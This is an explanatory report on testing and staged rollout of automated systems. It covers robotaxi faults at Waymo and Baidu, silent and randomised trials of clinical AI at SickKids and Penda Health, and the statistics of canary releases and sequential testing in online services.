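The Austin figures from January suggest some improvement. CBS News reported at least 24 violations there, including at least four after the update. If the school year began in mid-August, that is about 1.5 per school week before the update and 0.6 after it, excluding holidays. The numbers are small and the sources count differently, but they are consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement" and not with its December claim that the fixes were sufficient.

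Waymo also says it has had no citations since March. This is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the law without receiving a citation.

Waymo's cars had thousands of bus encounters a week, so the company did not need a year to test the fix, but violations are difficult to recognise. If a car wrongly detects a bus's signals as off, its log will record a lawful pass. In the January case, the log would contain a stop, a question, an answer and a departure, with no error marked. Someone has to compare the logs with video that does not depend on the car's detection, preferably from the bus.

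Reuters counted 19 school-bus violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The cars may have had more trouble with school buses in those cities than elsewhere, or the districts there may have looked harder for violations. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that local equipment mattered, but doesn't prove it. Waymo could record every type of local school bus when it maps a new city. Otherwise, a service that opens in June could run for its first two months, during the summer break, without encountering many school buses.

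Waymo responded more cautiously to two other faults in 2026. Its cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps by 20 April while it worked on a permanent remedy. Cars could also enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a software fix. In both cases the company returned to a more limited stage of rollout for those conditions, much as the Austin district had asked it to do around schools.

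### The Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported more than 100 stopped cars and no injuries. Some passengers could open the doors but were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

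Reports differ on whether Baidu had hundreds of cars in the city or more than 1,000, so the cars that stopped may have been a tenth of the local fleet or a much larger share. There is no evidence that every car stopped that evening. Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day.

The cause is still uncertain. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters for a preliminary finding that a Baidu engineer, trying to collect data, had ordered the moving cars to stop. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) instead says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were as a safety response. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

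Either explanation would make this a common-cause fault, and distance driven is a poor measure of protection against such faults. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Apollo Go had covered more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver. But as with the pharmacy chain's central drug list, only the length of time matters, and a year without a mass stoppage is still consistent with a true rate of up to three a year.

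A common-cause fault also means many people need help at once. One passenger saw a message that staff would come within five minutes, but nobody came. If 100 cars stop and ten tow crews each take half an hour to recover a car, the last passengers will wait about five hours. The San Francisco queue formed in the same way, but for remote staff instead of tow crews.

Baidu resumed service in Wuhan gradually. People saw its cars there from early July, some with safety drivers. In August it reopened to customers in outlying districts but not in the busy centre, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). This limited reopening would limit the disruption from another stoppage. The public can learn little from it about whether Baidu has removed the cause, because months could pass without a stoppage even if the cause remains.

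### Testing for the next size of fleet

Operators can look for these faults before they add cars. For remote support, they can run a load test at the fleet size they plan to reach. If each member of staff at the invented desk from earlier can answer one request a minute, San Francisco's 1,200 cars, each sending two requests an hour, would keep 40 people fully occupied. A fivefold increase would require 200. Waymo could test its own desk with a drill that replays five times the requests of 20 December to the people who would have to answer them. The drill should measure wrong answers as well as delays, since hurried staff are likely to make more mistakes like the one in Austin.

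The drill should also simulate the streets, because requests alone would not show which cars are blocking others or how a delay at one junction leads to more requests from the next.

Robotaxis need separate tests for power cuts and lost connections. After the San Francisco outage, Philip Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, and then even a large remote staff could not help. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, requires cars to rely on their own on-board systems when communications or remote assistance fail.

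An engineer can test how a car responds to losing its connection by cutting one car's connection on a closed track, then repeating the test with a few cars on quiet streets at night, with safety drivers aboard. The tests should include an elevated road. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable on a slow residential street, but it is dangerous on a ring road, where the car should try to reach an exit or the shoulder.

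A limit on fleet density helps with problems that the tests miss. If the staff can answer 600 requests an hour and each car may send two, the operator should have no more than 300 cars in any area that could lose power at once. A permanent limit means longer waits for riders every day. A temporary limit, applied only when an outage begins, would delay riders much less, and the operator could withdraw the empty cars first. Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But a temporary limit works only if the cars can still receive instructions, so it would not have helped much in Wuhan if the cloud connection did fail.

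After a change to the software, the operator can repeat an early stage for the part of the service that the change affects. A school bus fix would require specialists in the cars near schools when buses are running, recording what the car was about to do each time they take over, but it wouldn't require a new map of Austin. If 20 cars each met ten buses a day, they would collect 3,000 encounters in 15 school days, enough to rule out a violation rate above 1 in 1,000 if none involved a violation. But at 5,000 encounters a week, that rate would still mean five violations a week. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take the same 20 cars 150 school days, most of a school year. Waymo would have to let the cars back near schools before it had that much evidence, and keep checking them against video from the buses.

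## Hospital and clinic AI: silent trials, then supervised use

Hospitals can first test an AI system on real patients in a silent trial, their name for shadow mode. If the predictions prove accurate, the hospital can move to supervised use, in which staff see the output and decide whether to follow it. The results can be very different from those of the silent trial, because supervised use tests the model and its users together instead of the model alone.

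### How a silent trial works

Before the trial, researchers fix the model version and the score threshold for a warning. The model receives each patient's data at the point in the visit when staff would eventually use its prediction. The researchers store the prediction immediately, and the clinical team treats the patient without seeing it. Once the researchers know the outcome, they count how often the model was right, overall and for groups such as girls, boys and patients scanned on a particular machine.

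The length of the trial depends on how soon the outcome is known. A hospital can check a predicted blood test result the next day, but it may take years to learn whether a baby's kidney needed surgery.

### The SickKids kidney model

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) built a model to predict from early ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery. The swelling occurs because urine does not drain properly. Most of these infants in the hospital's data never needed surgery, but doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may order tests that involve radiation and a catheter.

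In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe testing a model they had developed on 1,643 ultrasound observations from 294 patients. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions for 523 new observations from 150 patients, and later looked up which patients had surgery.

The table gives sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

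| Model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A fifth of the development data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side of kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| With new images saved as JPEG files | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained, with the same image fix | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

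In the first silent trial the model flagged every kidney, which raised its sensitivity from 92% to 100%. A hospital that looked only at sensitivity would have concluded that the model had improved.

The new patients were younger than the earlier ones (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Kwong and colleagues adjusted the model for both differences, which hardly helped. The cause was mostly the file format, which had changed from JPEG in the development images to PNG in the new ones. Cropping and adjusting the new images in the same way as the old ones made no difference, but saving them as JPEGs and loading them again raised the AUROC to 0.84.

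The original test could not have revealed this fault, because its images came from the same set of files as the training images. Live use probably would have revealed it, since doctors would soon notice a model that recommends surgery for everyone. A format problem on only one of the hospital's scanners would have been much harder to spot.

The researchers had used the same patients to find the repair, so the repaired model's 0.84 was not an independent result either. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial, with 711 observations from 202 patients. Of the observations, 75 were of obstructed kidneys and 636 were of unobstructed ones. At the sensitivity and specificity in the last row, the model would flag about 74 of the obstructed kidneys and 305 of the others, so about four out of five flags would be false alarms. It would correctly clear about 331 kidneys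 and miss only about one that needed surgery. That makes it more useful for sparing babies further tests than for choosing which of them to operate on.

Kwong and colleagues also report a sensitivity above 90% in every patient group, but some groups were tiny. The 100% for girls is based on six observations of obstructed kidneys, and the exact 95% bound for six successes out of six allows a miss rate as high as 39%. They also report a specificity above 50% in every group, although their table shows 48% for kidneys swollen on the left side.

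### How silent trials vary

Few formal rules govern silent trials or supervised use. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises an international review that found no formal guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in how researchers conduct them. Some trials used measures that were not clinically useful. Others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

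The review is part of CANAIRI, an international project to develop guidance for silent trials. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, was also one of the SickKids researchers. The project's 2025 commentary, *Artificial intelligence in context*, argues that hospitals make too little use of silent trials and check too few things when they run one. Besides accuracy, a silent trial can test whether the system fits into the hospital's computers and daily routine, which warning threshold works best, and whether the model treats local patients fairly.

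The SickKids trial covered several of these points. For example, it surveyed families and found that they knew little about how the hospital would use the model in their care. But a separate research team ran the model on the images, so the trial tested the predictions more thoroughly than the model's connection to the hospital's own systems.

McCradden wants silent trials to be mandatory for hospitals that adopt AI tools. The SickKids trial is a good argument for this, because it found a complete failure at almost no risk to patients. But the requirement would achieve little without a standard for the trials, because a hospital could satisfy it by running any model for a month and publishing one measure of accuracy.

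### What hidden predictions cannot test

A silent trial does not measure how staff will respond to the model. Suppose 100 patients are in danger and the model flags 90 of them. If staff later act on only half of those alerts, the tool helps 45 patients. If they trust the model so much that they stop looking closely at unflagged patients, they may also miss some of the other ten whom they would have caught on their own. The sensitivity measured in the silent trial would be 90% in either case.

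Once staff act on a model's output, they change the data that the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to develop a serious infection, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. In a silent trial, 40% of the alerts are right. In live use, doctors treat these patients early and prevent 30 of the infections. Only 10% of the alerts now seem right, but the drop is due to successful treatment. Retraining the model on those records would teach it to rate such patients as low risk.

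The kidney model has the opposite problem. It predicts whether a baby will have surgery, which is the surgeon's decision. If a surgeon operates because of the model, the prediction comes true even if the baby didn't need the operation.

An operator can avoid both problems by continuing to hide the output for a randomly chosen group after launch. A chain of clinics in Kenya did this in 2025.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

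Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the medical record whenever a clinician finishes a section. It shows a green tick if it finds no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up alert for critical problems. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can reject its advice.

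In February 2024, Penda had introduced an earlier version that gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, the true rate of unsafe advice could still be as high as 3%, or 12,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. Clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically.

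*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports Penda and OpenAI's test of that version at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to see the alerts, and AI Consult ran in shadow mode for the rest. After some staff left, the AI group had 57 clinicians and the other group had 49. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its figures for the two groups, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579.

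A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. The table shows how many fewer errors the panel found in the AI group, with 95% intervals.

| Type of error | February (first month) | March and April (main period) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer (5 to 27) | 32% fewer (22 to 41) |
| Choosing tests | 14% fewer (3 to 24) | 10% fewer (1 to 19) |
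| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (−6 to 17) | 16% fewer (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (−3 to 11) | 13% fewer (7 to 18) |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. So the raters still found a treatment error in about half the visits where the clinician had AI help.

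### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At the start, this was 35–40% in both groups. Penda had also logged the alerts hidden from clinicians without AI Consult, so it could see that clinicians with the tool were doing little better. Its staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so the problem was that clinicians were either not seeing them or not acting on them.

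One reason was that answers often came too late when so many clinicians used AI Consult at once, a problem earlier tests had not shown. Penda rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. From March it also coached clinicians, appointed an enthusiast at each clinic to help colleagues, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

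The faster software and the coaching came within weeks of each other, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. Penda also revised its instructions to the model during the first month. The intervals in the table overlap, and chance may explain part of the improvement in diagnosis and treatment. But unresolved alerts fell by a large amount, and the comparison group makes that fall hard to attribute to the season or the mix of patients.

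Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. To find out whether this lasts, Penda would have to hide the alerts from those clinicians for a while and see whether their first drafts got worse.

### Hidden warnings and patient safety

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, five of them from the group without alerts. In three of those five cases, AI Consult had produced hidden red alerts that might have prevented the error. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the hidden alerts had called for closer checks of the heart and lungs. In the first month, an infant with low oxygen in the AI group died after several red alerts. At that time, the alerts did not always appear on the clinician's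 screen.

Anyone who runs a silent trial therefore has to decide beforehand whether someone will watch the hidden output and intervene. Penda could not have acted on every hidden red alert without ending the comparison, because 40% of visits in the group with hidden alerts ended with a red one. But it could have chosen a few danger signs, such as chest pain or low oxygen, and shown those alerts to everyone.

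### What the ratings leave open

The raters judged what clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Raters can score a fuller note higher even if the patient receives the same care. Clinicians also knew that Penda was tracking their unresolved alerts, and they could sometimes clear one by adding a sentence. When OpenAI's models, rather than doctors, rated the notes, the measured drop in treatment errors was larger (19–22%). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians were already writing for an AI to read.

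The doctors also often disagreed with each other. When two of them rated the diagnosis in the same visit on a five-point scale, their scores were within one point of each other only 69% of the time.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a design that depends less on notes. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted care plans and could revise them after feedback from an AI model. Doctors at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, then assessed the plans without knowing which had AI help. The researchers also compared the plans with laboratory tests for common conditions.

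Penda's data from patients are inconclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure, since those who had received unsuitable medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3%).

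OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and all but one of the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. Random assignment, and raters who did not know which group each case came from, limit how much these ties could have influenced the result, but an independent trial was clearly desirable.

### The later randomised trial

That trial started four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at all 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

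The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the other, while another had 329 and 24.

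Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had led her to refer a child who may need surgery and whom she would otherwise have sent home. Several such cases could occur without visibly affecting the results of a trial in which about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure.

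The notes improved with AI Consult, with 74% higher odds that experts considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a summary from the University of Birmingham, one of the institutions behind the trial, presents this as the main finding. Better notes are weaker evidence of benefit than a change in patients' health would be.

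The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified 72% of the time. Since most of the advice was good, clinicians seem to have erred more often by ignoring it than by trusting it too much.

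The trial introduced no extra incentives for using the tool, whereas the earlier study had coached clinicians and ranked them. A clinic that buys similar software without the coaching would probably see results closer to the trial's. The trial may understate the benefit, because some clinicians in its comparison group may have learned from AI Consult in the earlier study, and a configuration error briefly switched the tool on for some of them.

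Reviewers attributed none of the trial's six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to AI Consult. With no serious harms from the tool among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,560 for the rate of such harms. At that rate, there would be about 250 serious harms in 400,000 visits a year. Agweyu and colleagues say that the trial could not detect rare harms, and that comparing rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

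### Starting sites in random order

Penda could switch AI Consult on for one clinician and not for another at the same clinic. But many tools change how a whole clinic works, so everyone there has to start together. A stepped-wedge trial suits these tools. Every clinic begins without the tool, then clinics switch it on one after another in random order until all of them have it. The operator can complete the rollout it already wanted while learning whether the tool works.

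Suppose a chain has four clinics and draws the order C, A, D, B.

| Clinic | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Off | On | On | On | On |
| A | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| D | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| B | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

The random draw prevents managers from starting with the best-staffed or most eager clinic, which would make the tool look better than it is. It does not remove the effect of time, because the months with the tool come, on average, two months later than the months without it. If a new training course reduces errors by one percentage point a month at every clinic, a simple comparison of months with and without the tool will show a two-point benefit even if the tool does nothing.

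The usual analysis therefore treats each clinic's error rate in each month as the sum

clinic's usual rate + effect of the month + effect of the tool (if it is on).

In months 2, 3 and 4, some clinics have the tool and others don't, so the analysis can separate the tool's effect from the effect of the month. In this example, the analysis would correctly find no benefit from the tool.

The formula assumes that each month affects all the clinics equally. If a flu outbreak fills clinic C just after it starts using the tool, the analysis will attribute some of the resulting errors to the tool. With only four clinics, one local event can distort the result. The clinics could also start in only 24 possible orders, so even the most favourable result would have a 1 in 24 chance (4.2%) of arising from the draw alone.

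The formula also assumes that the tool has its full effect from the first day, which was not true at Penda. Suppose the tool reduces errors by one percentage point in a clinic's first month with it, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth. The average benefit across all the "on" months in the table is two points. The standard analysis would give only half a point, because it partly compares clinics that have just started with clinics that are still improving. The operator can correct for this by estimating a separate effect for each month of use, but estimating these effects with any precision requires more clinics.

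A fixed timetable can also conflict with the gates of a staged rollout. If the chain postpones clinic D because clinic C is doing badly, the starting dates depend on the results, which makes the comparison less reliable. The chain should still stop if patients are being harmed, but it can decide beforehand which results would justify a stop and ignore smaller changes.

Clinics suit this kind of trial because treating a patient at one clinic seldom affects patients at another. The FAA would have had more difficulty using it for SMART, since rerouting flights in one region changes the traffic in the next.

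## How online services compare a new version with the old one

An online service can run two versions side by side and assign users to them at random. Both versions then face the same holidays, outages and busy hours, so the operator does not have to separate the effect of the new version from the effects of timing, as a chain of clinics does. Canary releases work this way, and some companies now use them for most changes. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen report that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for food delivery, puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary, and they expect the practice to matter more as AI writes more of the code.

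### One canary release, step by step

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its Site Reliability Workbook, follows a small web service that supplies data such as product prices. The new version has a defect that makes 20% of requests fail. If it replaced the old version everywhere, one request in five would fail until engineers repaired it. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, the share of all requests that fail because of the defect is

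0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

At a million requests a day, an hour of the defect would cause about 8,300 failures in a full release and about 420 in the canary. Google assumes that detection and rollback take the same time in both cases. That assumption is reasonable for a defect this large, but not for a slight one.

For the same reason, the defect can be hard to notice. The error rate across the whole service is 1%, which the operator may mistake for an ordinary bad day, so errors have to be counted separately for each version.

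The right share of traffic for a canary depends partly on how long it can run. A team that releases 20 times a day cannot watch each version for a week, so it must send each canary more traffic per hour to learn the same amount. Google advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. It also warns against running canaries during quiet hours, since many performance problems appear only under heavy load.

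The control group is the rest of the service, which keeps running the old version. Google considers it risky to replace the old version everywhere and compare results from before and after the change. After a Monday release, for example, that would mean comparing a working day with a weekend.

Google prefers to compare versions by failed requests and response times, because users notice both. Processor use is a poor measure, since it can rise without affecting anyone. Google suggests at most a dozen measures, but even that can be too many if each has its own alarm. If twelve independent measures each have a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

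Each measure also has to cover the right period. If a team judges a 30-minute canary by the errors in the past hour, an incident that ended before the canary began can count against it.

The last choice is what triggers a rollback to the old version. In Google's example, software compares the two error rates and stops the release if the canary's is too far above the control's. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared Google system that makes such comparisons automatically. The release process can then continue, roll back or alert a person. The threshold for stopping depends on how much data the canary collects.

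### How many requests a comparison needs

Let p₁ be the old version's error rate and p₂ the new version's. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation for the number of requests each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (its statistical power), so it would still miss one such fault in five.

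The table applies this to a 20% increase in errors at two starting rates. The last two columns assume a canary with 5% of the traffic and a control group with the other 95%.

| Error rate, old and new | Requests per group, equal groups | Requests in a 5% canary | Time needed at 1 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1.2% | 42,700 | 24,300 | 12 hours |
| 0.01% and 0.012% | 4.3 million | 2.5 million | 49 days |

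The second comparison needs about a hundred times as many requests as the first. When errors are rare, 1 − p is nearly 1, and with p₂ = 1.2p₁ the formula for equal groups simplifies to

n ≈ 7.85 × 2.2p₁ / (0.2p₁)² ≈ 432/p₁.

If p₁ is a hundred times smaller, n is a hundred times larger. Successful requests provide very little information here. At either error rate, the operator needs about 430 errors in the control group to tell a 20% increase from chance, and rare errors take longer to accumulate.

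In both rows, the 5% canary causes about 49 extra failures by the time it has enough data. A second stage designed to find the rarer problem has to handle a hundred times as much traffic, but it need not do more harm if the errors are equally serious.

No operator would run a canary for 49 days. Splitting the traffic equally would cut the time to about nine days, which is one reason to have a stage at 50% before full release. Google recommends a similar progression, with a small first stage to look for crashes and failed requests, then a larger one to check measures that need more data.

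### Why checking repeatedly causes false alarms

The formula applies to a test that the operator runs once, after collecting all the data. But engineers don't want to wait 12 hours to learn that the new version is broken, so they check the results repeatedly as the data comes in. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that engineers at Netflix were doing this with tests designed to be run only once.

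Each look at the results gives a random fluctuation another chance to cross the threshold. With a 5% threshold, ten evenly spaced looks give about a 19% chance of a false alarm. The chance would be 40% if the looks were independent, but each one includes the data from the looks before it. An engineer who keeps looking forever is certain to get a false alarm.

Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canary releases in which the two versions were identical. They applied each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. One standard test raised false alarms in 64 of the 100 runs, and another did so in 57. Their own test, which accounts for repeated checks, raised none.

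The test is sequential, meaning that its limit on false alarms holds however often the operator checks. Netflix used it on the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. At each moment after viewers press play, the test compares the share of films that have started on the old version with the share on the new one. If the new version's share is lower at any moment, more of its viewers are still waiting. Comparing the shares at every moment can reveal a problem that an average would hide, such as much longer waits for people with slow connections and slightly shorter ones for everyone else.

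The observed curves differ from the true ones by chance. After n films, the test allows a margin of

ε(n, α) = 0.85 × √{[ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)] / n}

around an observed curve, where e ≈ 2.718. With probability at least 1 − α, the true curve stays within this margin at every x and after every observation. The margin, which Lindon and colleagues took from earlier work by Howard and Ramdas, shrinks as n grows. The ln ln(en) term grows extremely slowly and pays for the unlimited number of looks.

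The test gives half of α to each version. It raises an alarm as soon as, for some x,

observed A(x) − observed B(x) > ε(n_A, α/2) + ε(n_B, α/2),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of films started on each version. With α = 1% and 10,000 films on each, both margins are 3 percentage points, so the gap has to exceed 6 points. If 80% of films start within two seconds on the old version and only 73% on the new one, the operator can stop the release.

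If the operator can check the results at any time, the margin around one curve is about twice as wide as it would be for a single check, at 10,000 observations and α = 5%. Since the margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, the operator needs about four times as much data for the same precision. Being able to check at any time is usually still worthwhile in a canary release, because the worst faults show up long before the full sample is collected.

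The operator also needs a rule for ending a test that detects no difference. Lindon and colleagues stop once they are confident that any difference is below a tolerance chosen in advance. With α = 1% and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the test ends after at most about 370,000 films on each version.

In one real canary, the test took 65 seconds to detect longer delays. The typical (median) delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several devices. A film that never starts has no delay to measure, so the test compared the time between one successful start and the next on each version, and found the problem in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say that Netflix's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. They chose both examples themselves, from a service with enormous traffic. On rarely used devices the test runs much longer,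 and viewing habits may change before it ends.

The method can be even faster if the analysis adjusts for how devices already differed before the test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that this adjustment clearly shortened a streaming canary test.

A limit on false alarms is especially important when rollback is automatic. A team that releases 20 times a day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would withdraw one good version a day on average. Engineers would then waste time looking for faults that do not exist, and might start to override the alarm.

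### Letting a harm budget set the size of each stage

An operator can use a sequential test to decide when to stop, but not to decide how many users to add next. Companies often follow a fixed schedule. Apple's App Store, for example, releases updates in phases over seven days. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) instead calculates each stage's size from the results so far and the total harm the operator is willing to accept.

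The operator chooses a measure where higher is better, such as minutes of use. It sets a negative budget B and a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding that budget. It also supplies a prior for each version's average and an estimate of how much individual users vary.

The effect of a stage is the sum, over everyone who gets the new version, of

result with the new version − result with the old version.

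Let R be the total over all stages. The algorithm aims to guarantee that

P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ.

Nobody can observe the same person under both versions at once, so the algorithm has to infer R from the control group.

It first divides the tolerance among the stages. With ten equal stages and δ = 5%, each stage's tolerance Δ satisfies (1 − Δ)^10 = 0.95, so Δ is about 0.5%.

After each stage, the algorithm updates its estimate of each version's average. If M users have produced a total score of S, the new estimate is

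(μ₀/σ₀² + S/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + M/σ²).

Here μ₀ is the prior estimate, σ₀² is its variance, and σ² is the variance between users. The updated estimate is a weighted average of the prior estimate and the data. As M grows, the data get more weight and the variance of the updated estimate, 1/(1/σ₀² + M/σ²), shrinks.

The algorithm then finds the largest next stage whose chance of taking the total past the budget is at most Δ. If the results follow a normal distribution, it can calculate this size by solving a quadratic equation. It never assigns more than half the users to the new version, because an equal split gives the most precise comparison. If even the smallest stage would be too risky, it assigns nobody to the new version.

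One of the settings that Li and colleagues simulate has ten stages of 500 users each, a budget of −500 points and a tolerance of 5%. The prior has an average of 0 and a variance of 100 for each version, and the variance between users is 10. The first stage then has 13 users. If the old version averages 0 points in that stage, the second stage would be:

| Average for the new version in stage 1 | Users in stage 2 |
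|---|---|
| 0 | 206 |
| −1 | about 140 |
| −5 | 56 |

The second stage is larger even when the new version looks five points worse. At the start, the algorithm had to allow for a version 20 or 30 points worse. The first stage made that very unlikely and used only 65 points of the budget. The method uses the budget to expand quickly, so an operator who wants to stop at the first clear sign of harm needs a separate test.

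In four sets of 5,000 simulated releases, the total harm exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, well below the permitted 5%. The method also produced a schedule similar to one that LinkedIn's data scientists had used in a real release, but this is weak support because Li and colleagues had only group-level figures from LinkedIn and simulated the individual users.

The guarantee assumes that one user's result does not depend on who else has the new version, and that earlier stages are a fair guide to the next. In a fifth set of simulations, the new version became worse with each stage, and the algorithm exceeded the budget. A fault that grows with the number of users, like the surge of requests to Waymo's remote staff, would break the guarantee in the same way.

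The budget also counts only net harm. If a new version gives 99 people one extra point each and takes 90 points from one person, the total is +9, so the loss does not slow the rollout. To guard against serious harm to individuals, the operator would have to choose a different measure or set a separate limit.

### When the two groups affect each other

A canary release compares users on the new version with users on the old one while both versions are running. But the operator wants to know how the service would perform if everyone had the new version, compared with how it would perform if nobody did. The two comparisons give the same answer only if each user's result does not depend on which version other users have. Statisticians call such dependence interference.

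Shared equipment is a common cause. Suppose the old version uses 60% of a database's capacity, and the new one sends twice as many queries for each request. The load on the database would be:

| Share of traffic on the new version | Database load |
|---|---|
| 5% | 63% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 120% |

When the new version receives 5% of traffic, both versions run normally. At 50%, both slow down because they wait for the same database. The comparison shows no difference at any stage, and the full release overloads the database.

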